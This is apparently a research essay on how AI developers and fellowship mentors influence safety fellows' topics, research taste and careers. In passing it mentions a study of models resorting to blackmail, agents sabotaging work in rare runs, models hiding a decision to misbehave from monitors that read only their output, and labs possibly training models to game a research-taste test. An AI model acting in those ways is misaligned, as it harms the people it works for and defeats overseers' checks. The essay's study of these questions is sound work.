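The blackmail study reflected badly on models from Anthropic and other developers. A result that damaged only Anthropic would be stronger evidence that fellows are free to embarrass their mentors' employer, because a flaw shared by several developers also supports Anthropic's argument that the whole industry needs more safety research.

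Staff at developers can face pressure to avoid embarrassing results. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. If mentors avoid proposing projects they expect reviewers to block, fellows will never hear about those projects. The remark is about employees of one company, and fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI may face lighter review.

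The launch list is a weak test of influence because it covers so much of technical safety research that most papers in the field would match some item on it, though a project on international treaties or bargaining between AI systems would not. The comparison can show how closely a project's question follows the mentor's previous work. These projects range from a direct repair of the mentor's tool to a surprising result about owls.

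### What $15,000 a month buys

A fellow's budget and model access rule out some research questions before any mentor expresses a preference. Prices vary by chip and model, so the figures below use round, assumed prices to show the scale.

If a suitable chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a fellow with $15,000 a month can rent 6,000 chip-hours, enough to run eight chips day and night. That is enough to adjust small open-weight models many times, as in the owl experiment, or to study their internal activity, but far too little to train a leading model. Training one in 2025 required more than 100,000 chips, according to Transformer. At the same price, 100,000 chips would cost $250,000 an hour, so a fellow's entire four-month allowance would pay for about 14 minutes.

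Testing finished models is much cheaper. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes, a short office simulation with 20,000 tokens of reading and 2,000 of writing costs $0.10 + $0.05 = $0.15. The fellow could test 16 models on 60 versions of a story, 100 times each, for 96,000 × $0.15 = $14,400. A large study like the blackmail experiment therefore fits in one month's budget.

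A fellow can afford fewer runs when the tasks are long. If an agent works for hours, reads two million tokens and writes 100,000, each run costs $12.50 and the budget covers 1,200 runs, or 75 for each of 16 models. If a model sabotages its work once in every 1,000 runs, the fellow has only about a 7% chance of seeing it in 75 runs. She could use all of the month's 1,200 runs on one model and raise the chance to about 70%, but she would have no other model to compare it with.

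These sums exclude several kinds of study:

- comparing two ways of training a model at the scale of the best current ones
- measuring rare misbehavior in long tasks across many models
- following a flaw through successive stages of a developer's own training
- inspecting the internal activity of a closed model such as Claude

More money could solve the first two problems, but solving the last two requires access that Anthropic's safety fellows mostly don't have. A July 2026 study on Anthropic's blog illustrates the first problem. It tests a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules of a model so that the developer can switch them off. Developers have to build in these modules from the start of training, so a fellow could test the method only in a small model and hope that the result holds for large ones.

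Outsiders may also overestimate what employees can do. Transformer reports that model access varies within companies, and that some staff describe having little more than academics do. Still, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication that work without model access feels less relevant to some researchers. This feeling could lead a newcomer to reject a worthwhile question even when she has everything she needs to answer it.

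Limits on budget and time may be another reason why fellows' topics resemble one another. Short tests of released models, small training experiments and studies of open-weight models all fit within those limits. Fellows with different tastes and mentors might all choose from these three, and the overlap would then be due more to the limits than to anyone's agenda.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

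Mechanistic interpretability is the topic on which critics have most directly accused a developer of shaping the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. His criticism of the research and his explanation of its popularity could each be true without the other, since a company's leaders might make a useful topic popular.

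Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study interpretability and language models, described a less centralized process in a 2024 paper. Newcomers to interpretability wanted advisers, and their demand pushed some established researchers in natural language processing (how computers handle human language) to embrace the subject. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," they wrote. Other researchers in natural language processing complained that the newcomers ignored the main academic venues and kept reinventing existing methods.

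In this account, funders play a role, as they do in Hendrycks's, but much of the pressure comes from students. Students may have become interested because of Anthropic's papers. If so, Anthropic would be influencing professors through their applicants, and a survey of mentors' employers would miss that influence.

Figures from independent programs give Hendrycks's explanation limited support. None of the six SPAR projects labeled interpretability had a mentor at a developer. One of them used representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop that looks for broad patterns in a model's activity instead of tracing its parts. In MATS's winter 2024–25 selection, interpretability attracted the most prospective mentors but had the lowest acceptance rate, which would be surprising if the panel had been promoting it. The number of mentor applicants is consistent with the claim that something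 had made the topic fashionable.

Funders are harder to assess. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Much of that money supports subjects other than interpretability, and the total doesn't show whether interpretability researchers got more than their share. Answering that would require data on grants and rejected proposals by topic, from before and after Anthropic's best-known papers.

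#### How researchers defend the work

Interpretability researchers mostly answer doubts about the field's value by pointing to practical uses. Lindsey (2026) argued in *Interpretability team priorities update* that developers increasingly need to inspect models' internal activity because models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads only what a model writes may then miss the model's decision to misbehave. Lindsey added that investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it caused an incident, such as breaking into a real computer system.

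Others defend the original ambition. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in a 26,000-word post that neural networks may be easier to understand than people had thought. AI researchers responded with both praise and skepticism, according to Newsroom America's summary of an October 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*.

These arguments address whether a fellow should choose the topic, but they don't explain why so many have. Lindsey's case is also partly a concession to the critics, because it came with a move away from the research program that had made Anthropic's team famous.

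#### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written in December 2025 by Smith, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and five others on the team, describes how this happened over the previous year. The team now wanted to solve problems directly relevant to making very capable AI go well, choose those where it had an advantage, and measure its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named as one influence Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested. The publication Transformer wrote that the company had effectively pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

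Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in research focus on December 3, 2026. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also began using other levels of detail to describe what models do.

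Fellows' projects from that year show some of both. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a fellows project in June on a new form of sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a model's activity into separate features. The improved J-lens, which followed in October, is closer to the team's new aims because it shows which concepts a model is using without fully explaining how the model computes them.

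### What a change of agenda could reveal

When a mentor changes direction for reasons unrelated to the fellows, comparing the fellows' topics before and after the change is unusually informative about the mentor's influence. Nanda and Conmy mentor in MATS and Lindsey mentors Anthropic's fellows, so both changes affect newcomers. Garg published the count of independent programs one day before Lindsey's announcement, so it is a convenient baseline for any later effect outside Anthropic.

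In an invented example, among fellows whose mentors changed direction, the share working on full reverse-engineering falls from 60% (12 of 20) in one cohort to 15% (3 of 20) in the next. Among fellows whose interpretability mentors did not change, it falls from 50% (20 of 40) to 40% (16 of 40), because the topic was losing popularity anyway. Subtracting this 10-point fall from the 45-point fall in the first group leaves 35 points, or 7 of the 20 fellows, as an estimate of the effect of the mentors' change.

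This estimate still mixes selection and steering. After the announcement, people who love reverse-engineering may apply elsewhere, and the mentors may prefer different applicants. Fellows who accepted places before the announcement would provide better evidence. If they switched to the new agenda along with their mentors, the mentors' switch probably caused theirs.

Former fellows are another possible comparison. Suppose that people who left Nanda's stream in 2024 and now work at universities also gave up reverse-engineering in 2026. They might still be following a mentor they trust, or they might have seen the same disappointing results as everyone else. Comparing them with researchers of similar experience who never worked with him could help distinguish these explanations. If both groups dropped the topic at the same rate, there would be little reason to attribute the change to Nanda.

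The same approach could test Hendrycks's claim. If Anthropic's preferences sustain interest in the subject, projects at universities and nonprofits should begin to move away from full reverse-engineering after Anthropic does, and by more than DeepMind's earlier change and the published results would explain. The effect might take years to appear, since PhD students and grant-funded projects change direction slowly. Lindsey's team also changed gradually, so no single date divides the records into before and after.

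Any such count would need finer labels than "mechanistic interpretability". A fellow who maps every component of a small model in 2024 and one who builds a monitor for coding agents in 2027 may both use that label, so the count would not show how much the work had changed. It would be better to record whether each project aimed to explain a whole model, detect a particular danger, or investigate one incident.

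### Earlier and later work

To tell whether a program steers fellows toward certain topics or selects people already inclined toward them, researchers need a record of what each fellow did before and after the program, because even a perfect list of projects would not show the difference.

Fellows' earlier work sometimes shows that their interest in a topic predates the program. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to several programs after a summer internship doing red-teaming research at an insurance company. If someone with that background goes on to red-team models under a developer's mentor, the interest came first, although the program may still have changed how they pursue it. A list of fellowship projects would leave out the earlier work.

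Later work is harder to interpret when the mentor's company hires the fellow. Alex Cloud, who co-led the owl experiment as a fellow, was working at Anthropic and mentoring for MATS by early 2026. Cloud's newer research might reflect a taste acquired during the fellowship, a taste Cloud had long before it, or Anthropic's priorities. *Where do AI safety fellows go* introduces a dataset of more than 600 former fellows and lists as an open question how the people each program selects differ in specialty and experience.

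The most useful histories would come from fellows who had published before the program and then went somewhere other than Anthropic, but these fellows are fairly rare. Of Anthropic's first 200 fellows, at most about 130 went elsewhere. If 40% of those had published research before they applied, which may be generous for a program that doesn't require it, 52 people would have work to compare from before and after the fellowship, or about nine in each of the program's six main research areas. Someone could read all their papers in a few weeks, but with groups that small, only a large change of direction would stand out from ordinary changes of interest. The comparison would also leave out beginners with no earlier papers, who are probably the easiest to steer.

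## What surveys and interviews show about research taste

A list of papers shows what fellows worked on but not how they decided it was worth doing. To assess this judgment, programs have asked fellows to rate their own, asked mentors to rate it, and set written tests. None of these methods reliably distinguishes good judgment from judgment that happens to match the mentor's.

### How fellows rate themselves

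MATS conducted a detailed survey of its winter 2023–24 cohort, in which 63 fellows worked under 20 mentors for ten weeks. It defined taste as good judgment about research direction, including which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test and when to abandon a line of work. The results are almost three years old, and MATS has since roughly doubled in size and changed how it selects people.

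Fellows rated their research taste from 1 to 10 at the start and end. A 1 meant needing a lot of guidance, a 5 meant noticing when one was stuck without necessarily finding a better direction, an 8 meant usually finding fruitful directions alone, and a 10 meant being ready to lead a team. The average rating rose by 1.35 points. Fellows reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53) and in knowledge of other organizations' research agendas (1.93).

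This scale mostly measures independence. Lena might arrive unsure what to do, adopt her mentor's view that sabotage is the most important problem, and leave able to plan sabotage experiments without help. She could honestly report moving from 5 to 8. A fellow who learned to find good questions that her mentor had never considered could report the same gain.

The survey also had no comparison group. When MATS asked fellows what they would have done that winter without the program, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. Those fellows would still have had some practice choosing research questions, so part of the 1.35 points would probably have come without MATS.

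### How mentors rate fellows

Halfway through the same program, mentors gave their fellows an average of 7.2 out of 10 for research taste. They rated it only once, so their scores can't show a gain. Mentors also differ in how they use such scales. One MATS mentor described giving 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and feeling bad about giving a 9 or 10 without an obvious reason.

Agreement with the mentor is harder to correct for. Lena appears to have good taste if she wants to drop an experiment that her mentor would also have dropped, and poor taste if she wants to pursue one that he considers pointless. When they disagree, it may take years to find out who was right. Her rating would rise whether she had learned to judge research better or only learned what he liked.

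In later cohorts, mentors gave no separate score for taste. Adding one might reveal little, because the scores they do give tend to rise and fall together. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, estimates that one overall impression accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in those scores.

### How often experienced researchers agree

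Mentors' ratings would be more trustworthy if experienced researchers mostly agreed about which projects are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this agreement in *TASTE* while building a test of AI models' research judgment. Baig was an Anthropic fellow, and the other two work at the company. Starting from 93 proposals presented in the fellows program, they had Claude write 135 new ones on similar questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, recruited through MATS and Constellation, then scored the new proposals from 1 to 5.

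Two researchers who compared the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Across all the revised judgments, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49%, so discussion alone did not improve it. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident in, and these made up fewer than one in five comparisons.

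Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
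| Confusing text, or doubt about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt | 11% |
| Other | 19% |

A mentor can easily correct a fellow who has misread something or missed a paper. In the top two rows, which cover 44% of the disagreements, "better taste" may just mean sharing the mentor's expectations and priorities.

The study probably understates how much researchers agree in practice. The same model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weak ones, so the rest were probably closer in quality than a typical set of beginners' ideas. The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it. When a confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart, others agreed 83% of the time, though this figure is based on fewer than 20 pairs. Experienced people can apparently recognize a large difference in quality.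 But a fellow choosing from a list already screened by a developer's staff is mostly comparing projects of similar quality, where this study found little agreement.

A program could use the same method to study its fellows. Suppose Lena, her mentor and several researchers elsewhere all score the same proposals, and Lena agrees with her mentor on 50 of 100 pairs before the program and 65 after it. If her agreement with the outsiders also rises, from 50 to 60, she has probably learned standards they share. If it stays at 50, she has learned her mentor's preferences. The outsiders would have to come from different parts of the field, or they might all share the same mistake.

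### A written test

For summer 2026, many of MATS's experimental streams asked applicants to take a research taste test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, from the same unsigned series, gives results for 393 applicants. An applicant counted as "ranked" if a stream put them on its list for an offer or the waitlist.

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
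|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Nearly met expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

When a ranked applicant was paired at random with an unranked one, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time. That is weak evidence that the test measures taste. Streams that had requested the test presumably looked at the results, which alone would produce some of the link between scores and rankings. If mentors prefer applicants who think as they do, the test may predict their choices by measuring that similarity rather than taste. Mentors had not yet evaluated that cohort's work, so the analysis could not compare scores with performance.

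The applicants who misused AI tools scored almost exactly as well as the top group. An AI model may be able to write an excellent answer, or reviewers may have mostly suspected AI use when an answer was unusually good. Either way, a high score on an unsupervised test is poor evidence of a person's own judgment.

MATS has also graded fellows on written research plans. In winter 2023–24, ten former fellows graded the plans, and the median grade was 76 out of 100. Fellows had to explain which danger motivated their project and how the project would reduce it, but a fellow can give a clear and convincing explanation for a project that someone else chose. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, also from the unsigned series, proposes checking such grades against mentors' evaluations and later publications. Of these, only the publications would be independent of the mentor's opinion.

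### Alternatives from research on AI models

Researchers who study AI models have tried other ways to measure taste, and some could work for people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) fixes the research problem and measures how efficiently a model designs experiments to solve it. By its definition, a researcher who matches a human expert's score with half the computation has twice the taste. A separate AI agent writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the result. Fellows could take such a test before and after a program without a mentor judging them, but it wouldn't measure how they choose problems, which is where a mentor's employer is most likely to have influence.

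In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models a research goal and some results, asked which direction to pursue next, and compared the answers with the human authors' plans. The models agreed with the authors 45 to 67.5% of the time. Trehan and Chopra did not treat the other answers as errors. They separated consistent preferences for a different direction, which made up 15 to 36% of the total, from unstable choices.

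The same distinction would help with fellows. A fellow who disagrees with her mentor every time, however the question is worded, has a view of her own, while one who keeps changing her answer may not have one yet. A mentor might give both low marks for taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has the opposite weakness for this purpose. It scores a model by how closely its proposals match what a research community publishes, so a fellow who conformed would appear to have excellent taste by that measure.

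### The dispute over where fellows wanted to work

Before a career fair in winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows which organizations they most wanted to see there. Only 23 answered, and their top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Mentors judged that 23 of the 56 fellows they evaluated (41%) could get an offer from a developer's safety team within a year if they wanted one. They thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 9 could found a new organization.

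When MATS published the poll, a commenter who worked in AI policy suspected that most fellows could do more good at government institutes, at METR or in new organizations. MATS answered that most of the cohort worked on topics for which developers had world-leading teams, and that a poll about a career fair is weak evidence of who plans to start something new. The commenter replied that the influence probably ran both ways, since people might want to join developers because of their research but might also choose that research because they wanted to join developers. MATS had chosen both the mentors and the fellows, so it could have chosen others with different interests.

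MATS had already acknowledged a similar risk, that backing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the field, since its 60 or so fellows were joining about 500 technical researchers. It said it had approached 25 people in governance and policy about mentoring in later cohorts, and that a lack of available mentors was the main limit.

A Google DeepMind employee, who admitted bias, defended the fellows' preferences. About 44% of the cohort had worked on interpretability, and the employee thought Anthropic's team was an obviously good place to continue that work. This is plausible, but it does not address how the fellows came to work on those topics. Polls at the start and end of the program, broken down by the mentor's employer, would have shown whether interest in working for AI developers grew and under which mentors.

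MATS also offered evidence that most fellows were not simply after money or status. Mentors rated how strongly the wish to reduce AI risk motivated each fellow, and the median rating was 8 out of 10. Another commenter objected that many of these mentors worked at or closely with developers, and so had made the career choice under debate themselves.

MATS found that developer staff rated their fellows' motivation lower than other mentors did, at 7.3 on average against 8.0. Of the fellows rated 5 or below, 63% had a mentor at a developer, compared with 27% of those rated higher. MATS thought that developer staff might be stricter judges, or might have less committed fellows, or both. The critic found the second explanation much more likely. The low-rated group probably contained only about eight people, so one or two different ratings would have changed the 63% figure considerably. Still, the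 results are some evidence against the suspicion that developer staff give top ratings to anyone who might want to join their company.

### What alumni credit

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni and received 123 responses from people in cohorts going back to the first. They named the ways in which the program had helped them:

- more research or technical skill: 32
- a stronger résumé: 30
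- professional connections: 24
- a reference from the mentor: 21
- individual support from MATS staff: 13
- something else: 6

Skill was the most common answer, although according to the unsigned page that reports these results, connections and a stronger résumé dominate and alumni named skill less often. The résumé, connections and reference add up to 75 mentions. But there are 126 mentions in all, so some people must have given more than one answer, and the totals don't show how many different people those 75 mentions represent.

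The survey can't show how many people improved their taste either, because the option about skill combined research and technical ability. A fellow who learned to write faster code and one who learned to choose better questions would both have picked it. Satisfied alumni with good jobs were also more likely to respond. The most important finding about influence may be that 21 people credited a mentor's reference, which confirms that some fellows had a practical reason to keep their mentor's good opinion.

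### How fellows and mentors describe the choice of project

In winter 2023–24, fellows most often reported that their mentor had "shaped" their project. Fewer had a mentor who assigned the topic or gave them a list. Some of the comments MATS published from less satisfied fellows described too little direction. One fellow valued the intellectual freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved. Another got almost no help from the mentor outside short weekly calls and relied on other people. A third, who had two mentors, realized too late that one wanted people to write code without asking about the larger purpose. The other mentor left the direction so open that the fellow felt mostly alone.

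A more satisfied fellow thought their mentor's advice on research directions was consistently good and that they would have done far less valuable work alone. This could well be true, but the fellow may have learned from that mentor how to judge research. Even if the praise is sincere, we can't tell from it whether the advice was good or the mentor was persuasive.

More recent accounts vary just as much. The 2026 fellow on Team Shard had mentors who encouraged original ideas, while the applicant who wanted a more reflective stream in 2025 mostly found mentors with specific hypotheses to test. Both wrote freely in public, but a fellow whose mentor had rejected her idea would have less reason to do so, particularly while looking for work in a field where the mentor's colleagues do much of the hiring. MATS also noticed that fellows sometimes avoided telling mentors about problems because mentors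 help decide who continues to the extension. This was one reason MATS gave fellows separate research managers.

Before the winter 2023–24 MATS program, many mentors hoped it would advance their own research agenda, but far fewer thought afterward that it had. This was the largest gap between the benefits mentors expected and those they reported. MATS attributed the gap to first-time mentors' high hopes for a ten-week program.

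There were exceptions, including among mentors who did not work for AI developers. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist, reported that an earlier cohort had led to a researcher being hired to work on her agenda. Another mentor wrote that a project on testing interpretability methods would not be getting done otherwise. Recruiting newcomers to an agenda is a normal part of mentoring, regardless of who pays the mentor.

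#### Projects that people avoid

Some influence is hard to report because researchers avoid a project before proposing it, so there is no rejected proposal to point to. The former OpenAI employee who described publication review to Transformer said that researchers who expected a refusal would ask themselves, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" He recalled that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right.

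His account applies to fellows only by analogy. Fellows mostly use public models and have less confidential information to reveal than employees, and Anthropic wants them to publish. If mentors drop ideas before pitching them, a survey of fellows would miss it. Mentors might reveal it if they were asked anonymously which ideas they had decided not to pitch, and why.

### Why taste could matter more as AI improves

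If Anthropic is right that judging what is worth doing matters more as models improve, a mentor's influence on research taste will have larger effects. A researcher who once completed two projects a year might direct AI agents to complete twenty. If her mentor taught her to undervalue some question, she would then pass over it twenty times a year instead of twice.

Recent tests support only part of Anthropic's argument. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the best models now design experiments more efficiently than human experts, and their advantage in computation has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Judgment about which experiment to run next is therefore becoming less scarce. The ability to choose good research questions may remain scarce. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that new models designed better studies than those a leading political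 scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Developers are also trying to improve models' judgment. In Baig and colleagues' test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. The comparison favors the people because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. On the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that Anthropic could now train models to score well on *TASTE*. One of its creators expected labs to try different training methods and keep those that scored well, but doubted that success on one test would carry over easily to others. If success did carry over, the preferences of ten researchers recruited through MATS and Constellation could influence many more projects than any of them will supervise.

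## Where fellows go next

Fellows take whatever taste they have learned into their next job, so a program's lasting influence depends partly on who employs them afterward. Anthropic hires roughly a third of its fellows. Most former MATS fellows still work on AI safety or security, but MATS's figures don't show how many do so at a developer.

### Anthropic's changing figures

Anthropic published figures on its fellows' papers and jobs twice in 2026, and the second set was lower.

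| | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers | Over 65% of fellows have published work from the program |
| Jobs | Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time |
| Total fellows | Not given | More than 200 since early 2025 |

The drop in papers may come entirely from how Anthropic counted. A fellow can produce a paper months before publishing it. The later figure also seems to cover everyone who has taken part, including people still working on their projects. If 37 of 200 fellows hadn't finished and 80% of the other 163 had published, that would be 130 people, or 65% of all 200. The program's output could also have fallen, but these percentages can't show whether it did.

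Anthropic's figures on jobs differ partly because the first counts offers and the second counts hires. A fellow who turns down an Anthropic offer to work at a university counts only toward the first. In a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, about 88% of American interns accepted the full-time offers they got (*Intern Conversion Rate Hits Highest Mark in Five Years*). If fellows accept at the same rate, offers to 40% of them would lead to about 35% joining, which matches the drop in Anthropic's figures. However, another Anthropic text from early 2026 used the 40% figure for fellows who had joined. If that wording was accurate, the share who joined did fall.

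A fair guess is that Anthropic has hired between 50 and 80 fellows. It has hired over 35% of fellows from past cohorts, and more than 200 people have taken part in total, including anyone still in the program. If 50 of the 200 were still in the program, 35% of the remaining 150 would be about 53 people. Both published figures are minimums, so the total could also be above 70, which is 35% of 200.

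An average over all cohorts also hides changes between them. For example, if 20 of the first 50 fellows joined (40%) and 53 of the first 150 did (35%), then only 33 of the next 100 joined (33%).

Such a fall wouldn't necessarily mean that later fellows were worse, since the rate also depends on the number of vacancies. In The Cognitive Revolution's January 2026 interview, Kidd said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size every year, and he believed that one person there had 18 direct reports. A team growing that fast can hire almost every fellow it likes until it has too few managers to supervise them.

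### What MATS alumni were doing in 2024

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of these alumni, 72 (46%) responded. Among the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% as independent alignment researchers. One respondent (1.4%) worked on capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful.

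Of the 72 alumni who answered the survey, 56 (78%) did alignment work. But they were only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni, so the true share could be very different. If none of the other 85 did alignment work, it would be 36%. If they all did, it would be 90%. Both extremes are unlikely, but 78% is more likely to be too high than too low, because people who have left a field are probably less willing to fill in a survey about it.

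The figure for capabilities work depends on a handful of people. MATS originally reported 7%, based on five alumni, and then removed two who had not finished a program in the right period. Two of the remaining three had responded too late to be included in the statistics. Including those two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thought this would be misleading because it had left out several other late responses.

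MATS also published how the three described their jobs. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one combined this with alignment work. The third worked at a startup incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety, which most people wouldn't call capabilities work.

A reader asked MATS what percentage of its alumni had gone on to work at AI developers in any role. MATS replied that alumni on developers' safety teams had mostly chosen the survey's alignment category. It said the survey data was incomplete and that it was separately finding out where each person worked. The survey puts a rough upper limit on the percentage, since only about half the respondents had a job or internship in alignment, and some of those were at nonprofits such as MIRI.

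The survey also found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a LessWrong post. MATS's review of its 2024 extension used a similarly broad definition of publication, counting papers, forum posts and codebases, and found that 75% of the 36 fellows had published something. Comparing these rates with Anthropic's 65% therefore wouldn't show which program is more productive.

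Some written answers describe the program changing a career. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Another thought they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. A third respondent said the experience had been slightly negative overall and had slowed their involvement in the field. MATS asked directly about negative effects, which is unusual for a program reporting on itself, but people with bad experiences may still have been the least likely to respond.

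### MATS's newer figures

In its advertising for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded startups in the field. A few months earlier, MATS had limited both figures to alumni who graduated before 2025, which makes sense because many of the 2025 fellows were still in the extension. But in the January interview, Kidd applied the 80% to all 446 alumni. He also said the figure includes independent researchers who live on grants, so it isn't the share with an employer.

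The closest MATS has come to a breakdown by employer is a combined total of more than 200 alumni working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations. Because this total combines three developers with a government institute and several nonprofits, it doesn't show how many alumni work at developers. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned series on MATS admissions, has a column headed "frontier lab" that includes between 50 and 100% of each cohort. The column isn't defined, and in one cohort everyone is also in the column for AI safety organizations, so it isn't a reliable measure of jobs at developers.

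Fellows who founded their own organizations are good evidence that a developer's mentors don't only train people for their own company. Marius Hobbhahn worked under Hubinger of Anthropic in winter 2022–23 and now runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. He believes Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and he has since become a MATS mentor himself. If he passes on what he learned, Hubinger's research taste will reach people who have never worked with anyone at Anthropic.

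### A dataset of nine programs

*Where do AI safety fellows go* describes a dataset that Christopher Clay compiled from LinkedIn profiles, covering 647 alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and policy, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal. About 80% of them worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams.

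That 4.5% is fairly low, which matters to anyone worried that safety programs supply staff for capabilities work. But it is a poor measure of recruitment as a whole, because it leaves out everyone on a developer's safety team, where most developer mentors work. It also leaves out Anthropic's own program, which isn't one of the nine. Clay says that, with more work, the dataset could show which fellowships feed which developers.

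The dataset has serious limits, most of which Clay points out:

- It includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni.
- Some of the 647 were still in a program, and a current fellow would almost automatically count as working in safety.
- Clay used AI tools to extract the data quickly and had no formal definition of safety work.

If the dataset covers a third of all alumni, the true share working in safety could be from 27% to 93%, depending on what the missing alumni do. For MATS, Clay found 218 of 446 people. A commenter suspected that many of the rest had left the field and no longer thought the program worth mentioning, but also suggested that some might have become senior enough to hide their participation to get fewer messages from strangers.

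Clay's counts of repeat fellowships are more reliable because they don't depend on judging what counts as safety work. About 11% of the 647 fellows did another fellowship afterward. The share was 20% for ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, but only 7% for MATS. Another 15% of MATS fellows had already done a fellowship elsewhere, so people tend to reach MATS late in their training. This makes it harder to trace a fellow's interests to a developer's mentor, because an earlier mentor may have shaped those interests.

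### Are the programs mainly for recruitment?

Recruitment is one of the main purposes of Anthropic's program, but it doesn't explain everything the company does there. MATS also recruits, but for the whole field rather than one employer. The evidence comes from what the organizers say, whom they admit, how many fellows a developer hires, what the other fellows get, and what fellows would have done without the program.

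#### Stated purpose

Anthropic told applicants in 2026 that it had designed the program "to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". That description doesn't mention hiring, though the company's advertisement for a program manager does. The two are compatible, since the company would like to keep fellows who do good research during the four months.

MATS is more open about supplying staff. In a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS describes its mission as solving "the talent bottleneck in AI safety and security". In 2023, it wrote that it prepared people to join existing organizations, found new ones or do independent research. Developers are among the employers it serves, but by this standard starting a nonprofit is as much of a success as joining Anthropic.

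#### Admission

Anthropic's preference for applicants who want a full-time job there is consistent with using the fellowship to recruit staff. However, the company doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for employees and retains an immigration lawyer to help. The program therefore turns away some people whom Anthropic could hire directly. This may only reflect the difficulty of sponsoring people who aren't employees, but it makes the program less effective for recruiting than it could be.

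MATS accepts people of every nationality, and about half of its fellows come from outside the United States. In its announcements, MATS doesn't ask applicants to be interested in any particular employer. An individual mentor may still prefer applicants who might join the mentor's team, and this preference wouldn't appear in MATS's general criteria.

#### Conversion rate

Ordinary internships are a useful comparison because employers openly use them to find staff. In NACE's *Internship Program Retention Rates Underscore Long-Term ROI*, employers call them effective recruiting tools. The 2026 survey of 284 organizations found that 63.1% of interns from 2024–25 became full-time employees. Interns accepted 88.3% of offers, which implies that about 71% of interns received one.

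Anthropic's rates, over 40% for offers and over 35% for hires, are well below these. The benchmark varies a lot from year to year. According to NACE's *Intern Offer and Conversion Rates Fall, Acceptances Rise*, employers made offers to only 62% of interns in the previous class. At that year's acceptance rate of 82.8%, about 51% of interns would have joined, which is still higher than Anthropic's hire rate.

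A company that hires a low share of its fellows may still care about recruitment, though. Many companies take on interns to fill entry-level jobs and hire most of them. Anthropic may need researchers who can soon work without much supervision, and a four-month trial is a good way to find them even if two out of three fellows don't get a job. If it tries out 200 people and keeps the best 70, it is arguably recruiting more carefully than a company that keeps nearly everyone.

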